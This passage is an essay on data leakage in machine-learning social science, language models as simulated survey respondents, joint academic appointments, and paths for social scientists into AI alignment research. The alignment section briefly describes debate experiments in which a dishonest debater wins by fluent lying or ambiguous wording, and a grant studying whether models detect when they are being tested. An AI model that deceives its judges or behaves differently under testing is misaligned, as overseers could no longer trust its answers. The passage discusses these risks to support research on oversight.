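Most researchers have the whole dataset on their own computers, so they have to keep the test data separate themselves. If they fail, they cause data leakage, in which a model benefits from information it wouldn't have when making a real prediction. The model is then more accurate in the test than it will be on new cases.

This can happen before anyone trains a model. Suppose a political scientist wants to predict which countries will have a civil war next year, but a third of her rows are missing national income. She uses a program that fills each gap by looking at similar rows, and it compares them partly on whether a war broke out. She sets some rows aside for testing only after this step. The filled-in incomes in the test rows now partly reflect whether a war broke out, because the program gave countries that went to war incomes like those of other countries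 that went to war. Her model can use this to score very well on the test, but it will do much worse on next year's countries, whose outcomes aren't known yet. She could have prevented this by setting the test rows aside first and filling the gaps without using their outcomes.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe eight kinds of leakage. The crudest is having no test set. Researchers may also prepare the training and test data together, as in this example, choose variables using both, or leave duplicate records in both. A model may use a variable that is a proxy for the outcome, such as predicting high blood pressure from whether patients take drugs for it. The test data may come from an earlier date than the training data, or include the same patients. Finally, the test cases may be unrepresentative, as in one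 study of autism that left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Their survey of the literature found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. This is a minimum, because most of the reviews they collected covered only the papers, not the code.

They then examined civil war prediction, where several papers had claimed that complex machine learning models were far better than logistic regression, a statistical method that political scientists had used for decades. Of 124 papers, 12 made predictions on a test set and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 had errors, and these were the only four that claimed complex models did better.

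| Paper | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Filled in missing values in the training and test data together |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values |
| Wang | Wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Included variables that stood in for the outcome |

When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage over the older ones disappeared in three of the papers and almost disappeared in the fourth, by Wang. They measured the advantage in AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. In Wang's paper, the complex model's lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The older models did about as well even though political scientists had designed them to explain past wars rather than predict new ones.

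Nine of the 12 papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One of them had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data. It reported an AUC of 0.85, but the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95.

Training could have prevented most of these errors. Keeping test data separate is basic machine learning, and putting a confidence interval on a comparison is basic statistics. A mixed team can still make such errors, as Muchlinski's co-authors included a computer scientist, Jingrui He. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend mixed teams, but they also want authors to answer 21 written questions about how they kept the test data separate and why each variable is legitimate. They found that these questions would have caught all four errors. A checklist helps because it makes someone on the team responsible for a problem that each member might assume another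 has handled.

Publication incentives made the problem worse. All four papers appeared in leading journals of political science or international relations, where a large improvement on an old method is attractive and reviewers seldom run the code. Even a well-trained reviewer who never opens the data is unlikely to notice that missing values were filled in too early.

### Language models in place of people

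In a newer practice, researchers use language models to stand in for survey respondents or experimental subjects. Leakage is a problem here because a model's training data may include a description of the experiment whose result it is asked to predict. The researcher describes a person to the model, shows it whatever a participant would have seen, and asks it to answer the questionnaire as that person would. Repeating this with a thousand descriptions produces a "silicon sample" in an afternoon.

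#### The early claims

In 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real respondents to an American election survey. Its answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, according to the summary in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026). The economist John Horton found that models qualitatively reproduced the results of several classic economic experiments. Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios and people's ratings.

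In 2026 the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and her colleagues published a more demanding test in *Nature*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and asked GPT-4 to simulate the participants in each condition. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. This was also true for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model couldn't have been repeating published results. Many of the earlier claims lacked this check, which is the right one for leakage.

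The model systematically overestimated the size of effects. It was less accurate on a second set of 15 very large studies, though still about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of experts. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, warned readers of the study not to mistake prediction for understanding.

#### Shaming and shaving

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue that the early tests were too easy because the scenarios resembled text from the models' training data. The team, four researchers from a technology faculty and one psychologist, took 30 of the moral scenarios Dillion had used and changed a word or two, or even a single letter, to alter the meaning substantially. They then asked people and models to rate both versions, with negative scores meaning that an action is immoral.

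| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator door before an elderly neighbour can get in | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closing the elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in | 1.22 | −3.28 |

People took the mosquito into account in their ratings, but the model's ratings hardly changed. The model's ratings also varied far less between runs than people's ratings varied between individuals. Schröder and colleagues also found discrepancies with Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million responses from 160 psychology experiments.

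These examples are weak evidence about what models can do now, because GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model from 2024 and the best current models probably wouldn't treat shaving a man as an insult. The objection behind the examples is harder to dismiss. Researchers run experiments to learn about situations nobody has tested, where a model's answers are least trustworthy. The *Nature* results suggest that models can often handle new experiments, at least when these resemble the survey experiments that social scientists usually run on Americans.

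#### Averages, groups and individuals

A model can get the average opinion right and still be wrong about which groups hold which opinions. The Pew Research Center compared simulated samples with real ones in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026). The simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. A company that relied on them would get a distorted picture of what young people or Republicans think.

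Simulations of particular people, sometimes called digital twins, have also done poorly. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a study that found the twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that even a simulated sample that matches survey answers may not predict purchases or votes, because people often fail to act on their stated intentions. This warning is a little more credible because it comes from a research programme run partly by Artificial Societies, and firms in this business would presumably prefer an easier test.

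#### Using simulations alongside people

The strongest argument for simulated participants is their low cost. A researcher with money for one experiment could simulate fifty designs and run the most promising one on real people. If the model is wrong, she has wasted some effort but hasn't published anything false. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) distinguishes this use from a second one, which combines a small human sample with many model predictions.

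van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when such combinations make a result more precise. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average prediction for a large group + average gap between real and predicted answers in a small group

Suppose a model predicts that 72% of 10,000 people support a policy. For another 500 people, chosen at random from the same population, it predicts 70%, but when the researcher asks them, only 60% do. The model overestimated support by 10 points in this sample, so the researcher subtracts 10 points from 72% and estimates 62%. The human answers remove the model's bias, however large it is, but how much precision the predictions add depends on how well the model predicts individuals. If its errors vary as much from person to person as the answers themselves do, the 10,000 predictions don't make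 the estimate more precise. The disappointing results for digital twins therefore matter even to researchers who don't plan to replace human respondents.

Better training may improve the predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model matched the distribution of human answers in unseen studies 36% more closely.

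Some of the misuse comes from gaps in training. Researchers who have studied survey methods should know to ask how a sample compares with the population, and those who have studied machine learning should know to ask what data the model was trained on. But developers rarely disclose all of that data, and they can change or withdraw a model, much as Google changed its search engine. Even a well-trained researcher can't repeat last year's simulation if the company has retired the model.

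### Explanation, prediction and who controls the data

Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, attribute many of these disputes to a division of labour. Social scientists usually try to estimate the effect of one thing on another and seldom ask how well their theories predict anything, while computer scientists usually try to predict outcomes without asking whether the predictions would hold if circumstances changed. Google Flu Trends, for example, predicted flu well as long as it came in winter and the search engine stayed the same.

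Hofman and colleagues want more of what they call integrative modelling, which uses knowledge of causes to predict outcomes in situations nobody has observed, and tests those predictions. Ashokkumar's study partly does this, because every experiment changes something and the model has to predict the effect, but the study doesn't supply the causal explanation. Hofman and colleagues also ask authors to state which kind of claim they are making, and they want computer scientists and social scientists to agree on common standards for open research.

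Researchers have been slow to change their practice. *The InterModel Vigorish* describes the Fragile Families Challenge as "widely heralded" for bringing tests on unseen data into mainstream social science, but praise doesn't show that other researchers have adopted such tests. The checklist has reached medical research. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a review of cancer biomarkers, recommends it but still calls leakage "a recurring problem" that undermines apparent breakthroughs.

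Lazer and colleagues (2020) discuss the institutional reasons in *Computational social science: Obstacles and opportunities*. As in the older hybrid fields, universities often discourage people in different departments from working together. Companies hold much of the most useful data, which they collected for other purposes, and they decide who may see it. The rules on privacy and research ethics have not kept up. Several of these researchers also worked on the Fragile Families Challenge or on Hofman's paper, so this is the view of people who have succeeded in the field despite the obstacles.

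Company data has since become harder to get in some ways. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to study Facebook. European law now requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to some data, which is a more promising remedy than additional training in web scraping.

Publication incentives are easier for the field to change, because its own members run the journals. Many economics journals already require authors to hand over their data and code. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun 4,452 of these packages from five journals, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. That is more than three quarters, though a flag may mean anything from a rounding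 difference to a wrong conclusion. Schwartz did the work as a contractor for Anthropic. Even so, editors could ask for a list of discrepancies from such a program before accepting a paper.

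## Joint appointments and careers across two departments

When a sociologist and a computer scientist write a paper together, each has a home department that can judge at least half of it. A researcher with a joint appointment has to satisfy both departments herself.

Suppose a university hires a psychologist to study how people judge answers from computers, and splits her post between psychology and computer science. Each department typically pays part of her salary and expects the same share of her teaching. Other duties are harder to divide. If computer science has 40% of her post, she can't attend 40% of each of its faculty meetings, and each department may put her on a committee without knowing what the other has asked of her.

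The promotion vote matters most. At some universities both departments vote, and she needs approval from each. If each department approved 80% of candidates like her, and the two decisions were independent, only 64% would pass both votes. The share is probably higher in practice, because a strong record tends to impress both departments. But these two departments are likely to disagree about what a strong record is, since only one gives much credit for conference papers. At other universities only the home department votes, and the second, or "host", department sends its opinion.

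### What a written agreement can fix

*Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (National Academies, 2005) attributes many of these difficulties to departments' control of hiring, tenure and promotion. Faculty who teach outside their department may get little or no credit for it. Departments also disagree about who gets the overheads from a grant, how to credit papers with many authors, and what standard to apply to faculty they share. Learning a second discipline takes time, but universities rarely extend the tenure deadline to allow for it.

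In the committee's surveys, 71% of individual respondents and 90% of provosts, who run universities' academic affairs, believed their institutions had major impediments to interdisciplinary research. Researchers most often named promotion and tenure criteria (18%) and budget control (16%). The respondents had come to a meeting on the subject or chosen to answer online, and the National Academies warned against generalizing from them to all interdisciplinary researchers.

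A university can settle some of this in a memorandum before anyone starts work. *Interdisciplinary Hiring, Tenure and Promotion* (2023), a guide for universities and their staff, advises against splitting service equally and recommends at least 60:40, so that the departments know what to expect. It also says the memorandum should cover everyone involved, including the committee that will decide on tenure. In the sample terms in *To thrive and prosper* (Pfirman et al.), the home department evaluates the researcher, but the memorandum has to specify how that department will collect the host's views. If the terms change, the researcher and both departments sign a new version. The American Psychological Association's *Appointment, Tenure, Promotion, and Merit Review Considerations for Psychologists* (2014) also includes a sample memorandum, with separate advice for early-career and senior staff.

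Specific clauses in a memorandum would protect the psychologist most. They might count a paper at a selective computing conference as equal to a journal article, cap her total teaching across both departments, and give her an extra year before the tenure decision. A spoken promise from a head of department is less reliable, because the head may have retired by the time she needs it. Even a written memorandum, however, would not change the opinion of a colleague who doesn't think her work is really psychology.

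### Courtesy titles and cluster hires

A university can also hire her into one department and give her a courtesy title in the other. The title puts her on the second department's faculty list and often lets her supervise its students, but it comes with no salary and usually no vote. A third option is a cluster hire, in which a university recruits several people to work on one topic, often in different departments.

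| | Split post | One department plus a courtesy title | Cluster hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Both departments | Home department | Depends on each post |
| Promotion | Both vote, or one votes after hearing from the other | Home department | Depends on each post |
| Work for the second department | An agreed share of teaching and service | Usually optional | Depends on each post |
| Main weakness | Two sets of demands | The second department may barely know her | Colleagues share a topic but may face different promotion standards |

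The third column is vague because a cluster is a group of researchers whom a university hires together, and their posts can be ordinary or split between departments.

The most direct comparison of these arrangements is *Superstars in the making?* (Biancani, Dahlander and colleagues, 2018), which used records from 1993 to 2014 to study Stanford faculty who joined interdisciplinary research centres. The centres attracted people who were already productive, and then increased their activity by more than courtesy or joint appointments did. Earlier work by the same group found that Stanford faculty published less after taking a joint appointment. A centre can offer money and colleagues without adding a second promotion committee, which may explain the difference. Stanford is unusually rich, so its centres may offer more than most universities could afford.

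### MIT's shared posts

In October 2018 MIT announced a new college of computing, with a $1 billion commitment and 50 new faculty posts. The financier Stephen Schwarzman gave $350 million of the money. Many details were still undecided, according to The Tech's *MIT to launch $1 billion College of Computing in September 2019* (2018). The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing later placed 25 of the posts in computing itself and shared the other 25 with other departments. It organises its searches for shared faculty around six topics, so it combines shared posts with cluster hiring.

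The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing has been hiring shared faculty since 2021. Six more in 2025 brought the total to 20, according to MIT SHASS's *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing welcomes 11 new faculty for 2025*, and the college still gives that figure on its page about the posts. By June 2024 it had announced 50 new faculty, shared or not, but some of them filled posts that departments already had, so that number doesn't show that the college had kept its whole promise.

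Each shared hire has one appointment in an academic department and another in either electrical engineering and computer science (EECS) or an institute for data and society. Bailey Flanigan, for example, has a doctorate in computer science and is an assistant professor in political science and EECS. She works on sampling, opinion measurement and the design of citizens' assemblies. Other shared hires are in philosophy, history, music and architecture. EECS reports to both the new college and the School of Engineering.

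The college doesn't explain on that page how the two sides divide salaries or whether both vote on promotion, although those terms largely determine how risky the posts are. Most of the junior hires probably haven't been there long enough to face a tenure decision, so it's too early to tell whether MIT can keep the people it has recruited to shared posts.

### Who stays in research

Several larger studies follow people who combine disciplines, whether or not they hold joint appointments. Berkes, Marion and colleagues (*Slow convergence*, 2024) tracked 154,021 people who earned doctorates in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013. They scored each paper by the share of its references from outside its main discipline, and each researcher by the median score of their papers from around the time of their dissertation. They treated a publishing career as over after five years without a publication.

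Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% of researchers had stopped publishing by year eight. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, reaching that point took more than 20 years. Most departures came early, when people were looking for faculty posts or approaching tenure.

The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped publishing sooner than people in the middle. This may partly reflect small numbers of papers, because a student with one paper can easily get an extreme score and is also more likely to leave research than a student with six. Leaving is not necessarily a failure, since a bioinformatician who joined a drug company in the 1990s may have stopped publishing and earned far more.

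People who began in one discipline tended to broaden their work later, which accounts for the overall rise in interdisciplinary research, while those who began by mixing disciplines tended to narrow. Berkes and colleagues see this as a waste, because interdisciplinary papers improved the second group's chance of avoiding very low citation counts more than the first group's.

The US National Science Foundation's Integrative Graduate Education and Research Traineeship (IGERT) programme supported interdisciplinary training for graduate students, and a successor still does. Berkes and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes helped students develop identities as interdisciplinary scientists. But a student with such an identity may still find that no department wants to hire her. Berkes and colleagues call such training programmes laudable but think helping people stay in research early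 in their careers could be very valuable. Good career results for IGERT trainees would be as hard to interpret as those of the summer institutes, because universities chose the students.

People who find a post in a new field seem to do well. In *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore linked the training and jobs of 107,039 tenure-track faculty in the United States from 2011 to 2023. Using a division of academia into 116 fields, they found that 37% worked in a different field from their doctorate. Those who had changed fields took an average of 1.8 years longer than others to get their first tenure-track post, and were 6.3% more productive over the next five years. However, the data exclude anyone who gave up during the longer wait, so the people who remained may have been unusually determined or talented.

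### Fewer papers, more citations

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko studied 854 scientists at 52 American research centres with ties to industry in *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015), a draft of an article they published in 2017. They scored about 32,000 articles by how many fields the references came from and how unrelated those fields were. A scientist at the 80th percentile for mixing fields published 24 papers and received 297 citations, compared with 26 papers and 253 citations at the 20th percentile. These citation figures leave out the effect of writing fewer papers. Once they include it, the overall effect of mixing fields on citations is slightly negative.

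They found little sign that reviewers were to blame. At the two journals they checked, papers that mixed more fields didn't spend longer under review. The delay seems to come earlier, while people are learning the material and trying to understand each other. The loss was smaller for people who kept working with the same collaborators, which is a reason to hire in clusters. It nearly disappeared in fields where interdisciplinary work is normal.

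Scientists who wrote separate papers for separate fields published more than others, and only those who combined distant fields within a single paper published less. A researcher who has to satisfy two departments might therefore be tempted to write a conventional paper for each.

Petersen, Majeti and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-disciplinary evolution of the genomics revolution*, studied 4,190 faculty in 155 American biology and computing departments. They classified each person by primary department and counted a paper as cross-disciplinary if it had faculty authors from both biology and computing. These papers received about 20% more citations than other papers by the same person. When they paired each cross-disciplinary paper with another that the same person had published within two years, with nearly the same number of authors, the advantage was 10.6%. This is good evidence for collaboration,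 but collaboration doesn't require a joint appointment. Many of these people presumably held ordinary posts and worked with someone in another department.

Reviewers at some journals may still be an obstacle to interdisciplinary work. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, studied 128,950 accepted and rejected manuscripts submitted to 62 journals from the Institute of Physics Publishing. They measured the breadth of each manuscript's topic, using its title and abstract, and separately the breadth of its references. An increase of one standard deviation in topic breadth was associated with a chance of acceptance 1.2 percentage points lower, while the same increase in reference breadth was associated with a chance 0.9 points higher. Journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary didn't penalise either kind of breadth.

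These effects are small relative to the journals' acceptance rate of roughly 50%. But the sample contained few papers that joined the physical and social sciences. It also left out submissions that Xiang and colleagues couldn't match to a public database, and many of those were probably weak papers that no journal published.

Authors who combine computing with social science report worse experiences. In *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a survey about publishing interdisciplinary research in software engineering, 14 participants gave examples of reviewers who lacked the necessary expertise. One reviewer had complained of "too few respondents" in a set of expert interviews, and another participant objected that qualitative research doesn't need hundreds of respondents. People whose papers were rejected may judge their reviewers unfairly, but a psychologist submitting to a computing conference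 could easily have the same dispute over sample size.

### Selection and padded references

Universities may offer joint appointments to people who are already successful, or to people whom neither department wants to pay for in full, so joint appointees may differ from their colleagues to begin with. Leahey et al. and Petersen et al. partly avoid this problem by comparing each scientist with herself. Scientists published less in years when they did more interdisciplinary work, and differences in talent between scientists can't explain that. But people also choose their projects. A biologist may call in a computer scientist only for her most promising data, and those papers might have attracted more citations anyway.

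Neither study compares shared posts with ordinary ones. MIT could eventually do so using promotion rates for its 25 shared posts and its 25 posts in computing. With so few people, only a large difference would be detectable, and the two groups would differ in other ways, but the university already has the records.

Citations are also a poor measure of whether methods moved between disciplines along with their checks. Leahey and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both use versions of this score:

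I = 1 − Σ s_ij·p_i·p_j

Here p_i and p_j are the shares of a paper's references that come from fields i and j, and s_ij is how similar those fields are, from 0 to 1. The sum covers every pair of fields, including each field paired with itself, for which the similarity is 1. A paper with 40 references, all to computer science, scores 0. Suppose the authors add ten references to psychology, and the similarity between the two fields is 0.2. The shares are now 0.8 and 0.2, and the score rises to

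1 − (0.64 + 0.04 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.26

The researchers haven't changed the experiment. They may have read the ten psychology papers carefully and redesigned their questionnaire, or quickly added the citations to please a reviewer. Xiang and colleagues also note that references are easy to add or remove.

Job titles can mislead in a similar way. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore compared what people published before and after moving to a department in a new field, and found that 77.5% kept to the same topics, most of them because they already worked on the new department's subject. Another 13.1% moved from the topics of their old field to those of the new one. This analysis would miss someone who brought a new method to an old topic, but a university that hires across disciplines still shouldn't assume that a new hire has learned a second discipline.

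Petersen and colleagues found that publishing habits did change. Computing faculty who worked with biologists published in journals with an average impact factor (roughly, citations per recent article) of 3.55, compared with 2.0 for other computing faculty. For biologists the difference was smaller, 8.58 compared with 7.1. The computer scientists had moved towards biology's way of publishing more than the biologists had towards theirs. That may have been sensible for their careers, but it doesn't show that either side took up the other's checks.

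### Junior and senior researchers

A junior researcher is probably safer in one department, with a courtesy title in the second, because only one department decides on her tenure. She should also look for a centre or cluster where she can keep working with the same people. She can then broaden her work over time, as the researchers with the longest careers in Berkes and colleagues' data tended to do. The evidence for this is moderate at best. It comes from studies of biomedical researchers, of one rich university and of collaboration, and none of these studies randomly assigned people to posts.

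One drawback of this design is that a courtesy title doesn't require her to spend any time in the second department, let alone the year or two of immersion that Collins and Evans had in mind. She would need to arrange something more demanding, such as a term in the second department's laboratory or a student the two departments supervise together. If only a split post is on offer, she should ask for a clear majority share in one department, a tenure vote in that department alone, and written terms before she accepts.

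A split post is much less risky for a senior researcher. If she already has tenure, she won't lose her job over two slow years. Some researchers even retrain at this stage. The National Academies' *Outcomes and Impacts of Convergence* describes Leahey's interviews with scholars who had tenure in one field and then won Mellon Foundation fellowships to pursue another. But Leahey and colleagues found that the loss of output was, if anything, very slightly greater for older scientists.

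The evidence that a split post is better than a courtesy title for senior people is weak, and the Stanford results support centres instead. The better argument for a split post is that it lets a senior researcher help other people. She can help decide what each department teaches and whom it hires, and she can sit on the committee when a junior colleague comes up for promotion with conference papers that the psychologists don't know.

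## Current routes from social science into alignment research

A social scientist who wants to work on alignment today is more likely to find a fellowship or research post than a joint professorship. Some of these openings trace back to a 2019 article.

### Letting people play the AI systems

Irving and Askell wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* while both worked at OpenAI. No AI system could then argue well enough in ordinary language to test debate properly, so they proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. Debate can fail even when its software works perfectly, for instance because judges prefer the more confident liar, and an experimenter can look for that failure without using any AI.

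OpenAI had already tried this informally. Two debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge couldn't. One debater had to tell the truth about it and the other had to lie. Both could draw rectangles on the judge's blank screen and describe what was inside them, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture until one pixel could show who was right.

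Irving and Askell didn't trust this result, because honest people could be winning for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. If a judge gave each debater 15 seconds to list as many details as possible, a human liar would probably start to stumble, but an AI system might lie fluently at any speed. In another trial, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions throughout.

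Experimental psychologists routinely deal with problems like these, which is roughly why Irving and Askell wanted to work with some. They asked for people who understood human cognition, behaviour and ethics and could design rigorous experiments, with or without machine learning experience. In a 2018 talk, Askell had named experimental psychologists and behavioural scientists in particular.

Social scientists would need to find out whether some people are reliably good judges, much as some amateur forecasters predict world events better than many professionals, and whether training could produce more of them. They would also need to find out whether good judgement carries over from one subject to another, because experimenters can only score judges on questions with known answers, while debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving and Askell couldn't rule out that this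 work would need tens of thousands of people to answer questions and judge debates.

### What became of the hiring

OpenAI said in its announcement of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that it planned to hire social scientists full-time. Its researchers had helped organise a workshop at CASBS, the Stanford centre that now runs a summer institute.

Some readers took the title to mean that there were jobs for social scientists of every kind. A computational cognitive scientist with the right training for the job later pointed out that the article described a much narrower role. It suited people with quantitative doctorates who had run many experiments on people, could program and were used to working with computer scientists. The scientist estimated that between zero and two such posts opened each year, but this was one person's impression, and the number has probably grown since.

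OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many social scientists it hired. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led a team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before joining the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* lists a research scientist post in cognitive science on Irving's DeepMind team. But one applicant for a DeepMind job of this kind reportedly faced coding and algorithm interviews and questions about neural networks in the early stages, and nothing about human-subjects research, so a good experimenter could have been rejected before being asked about experiments.

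The research itself did go ahead. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that in OpenAI's debates between people, a dishonest debater could win by using ambiguous language. For example, a debater could say that a method is "fast" and, when challenged, claim to have meant only that it is faster than the alternative. To prevent this, they proposed letting the opponent cross-examine a copy of the debater from before the challenge. That should be possible with an AI system, because its developers can save a copy, but AISI's cognitive science agenda notes that experimenters can't fully reproduce it with human debaters.

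Irving posted this agenda in August 2025, and many of its questions come from the 2019 article. The agenda covers how to train a model with help from human raters who know less about the task than the model does. One idea is to give more weight to more confident raters.

Suppose three raters compare answers A and B. Two prefer A with 55% confidence, and the third prefers B with 95% confidence. A majority vote would choose A. A common way to include confidence is to convert each rating into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and add them up:

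for A: 2 × ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.40

for B: ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

B now wins easily. This is an improvement if the third rater is right about 95% of the time when she says she is 95% sure. If she is just a confident person, her rating has decided the result for no good reason. Psychologists can check this by comparing people's stated confidence with how often they turn out to be right. An engineer who used the formula without that check could easily make the model worse.

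### Fellowships, posts and grants

Four current routes publish enough detail to compare.

| | PIBBSS fellowship, winter 2026–27 | MATS, autumn 2026 | AISI research assistant, 2026 | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About three months | Ten weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | Six months | Varies (one grant lasts two years) |
| Supervision | One dedicated mentor | One or more mentors, for at least an hour a week, and usually a research manager | AISI research scientists | AISI researchers can advise |
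| Intended for | Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers | All backgrounds and levels of experience | Graduates, including early doctoral students | Established research teams, mostly |
| Money | $3,000 a month, housing and a return flight | $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing | £65,000 to £75,000 a year | £50,000 to £1 million per project |

Principles of Intelligence, formerly Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), runs a fellowship that has kept the old name. *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* invites about 20 people to Cape Town to work on projects that connect their own field with AI safety. More than 73 people have completed the fellowship since 2022, and some now work at Anthropic, AISI or universities. The call gives no breakdown of them by discipline.

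PIBBSS's list of relevant fields includes cognitive science, linguistics, ecology, and political and economic theory. It doesn't mention experimental psychology or sociology, though it isn't meant to be complete. PIBBSS seems to want ideas about how intelligent behaviour works more than people who can run a survey. An analogy between a neural network and an ecosystem may be useful, but a three-month fellowship is a short time to find out where it fails. Collins and Evans thought ordinary fieldworkers took a year or two to learn to talk a field's language. But fellows arrive with years of training in their own field, so they should know which of its findings to trust.

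MATS is much larger. Its name now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* counts 446 fellows over four years. For the winter cohort, which starts in January 2027, MATS lists seven tracks, including policy and biosecurity but not social science, so a psychologist would have to find a mentor within one of those seven. Each winter fellow gets $24,000 for computing. MATS lists no equivalent budget for paying experiment participants, although it may well provide the money when a project needs it.

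MATS says on its website that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and that the programme has produced more than 215 publications. An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, found that 68% of alumni had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, a web forum. A forum post gets comments within hours, often from people who know the subject, but it has no editor responsible for finding a reviewer who understands sampling.

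According to an unsigned analysis of MATS data, 123 alumni chose to answer another survey in 2025. Of these, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs and 24 with giving them professional connections. Successful alumni were more likely to take part, according to the same analysis. As with the Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science, nobody has compared the people admitted with similar applicants who narrowly missed out.

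UK AISI hires people to run experiments in-house. In *Research Assistant*, a job advertisement, its Human Influence team asks for experience planning and conducting experiments on people, strong coding in Python or R, advanced statistics, and knowledge of how developers train and evaluate the latest models. That is a lot to expect of someone who may have only a bachelor's degree, though the team encourages people who don't meet every criterion to apply. The bioinformatics employers of 2014 similarly wanted one person to know programming, statistics and molecular biology.

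The research assistants work on large randomised trials and can become lead authors. The team says it recently completed the largest study yet of how persuasive conversational AI is. By contrast, *Research Engineer* lists experience of human–AI experiments and a social science specialism as desirable extras for an engineering job in AISI's societal impacts work.

The Alignment Project funds research elsewhere. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 teams applied to the first round, 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants averaging about £450,000. One grant pays for five researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen to spend two years studying whether models can detect when they are being tested.

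The successful projects include work in economics and cognitive science, but AISI doesn't say in its announcement how many came from each field. It describes three in detail. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences, and when it should forget what it has learned about them. AISI mentions no experiments on people in its description of this project, and the other two are about the design and training of AI systems.

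The awards date from February 2026, so it's too early to judge them by their results. AISI said then that a second round would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A university is unlikely to create a permanent post in response to a fund that may not return.

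AI companies also employ people to do social science. Anthropic, which ran the survey of 1,260 social scientists described earlier, has a team that studies how its systems affect society. The large companies don't seem to publish how many social scientists they employ or what those people studied, so this route could be the largest or one of the smallest.

A doctorate designed to combine alignment with social science is harder to find. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* introduces doctoral students the foundation supports, but they earn their degrees from ordinary university programmes. One of them, Shashank Reddy Chirra, works at Oxford on AI agents that can negotiate and debate. Another studies applications including collective decision-making and has two earlier degrees in computer science. A psychology student could presumably combine the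 subjects the same way if she found a supervisor in each, but she would have to design most of the training herself.

### Where to publish

Researchers who bring social science to AI have two well-established conferences. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computer science society, runs the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). FAccT accepts work from computing, law, the social sciences and the humanities, much of it on how automated decisions harm particular groups. ACM and the AI society AAAI jointly run the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which covers a similar range of disciplines but includes somewhat more philosophy.

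Both conferences publish proceedings but, like ICWSM's social science track, have let authors print only an abstract and send the full paper to a journal. Neither is mainly about alignment, so a paper on whether people can judge AI debates may need some explaining to reviewers.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a newer, independent association, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. The association deliberately put both safety and ethics in its name, because researchers on the two subjects have often worked separately. It invites research papers on both, as well as speakers from government and industry. It is too new for promotion committees to have a settled view of how much a paper there should count.

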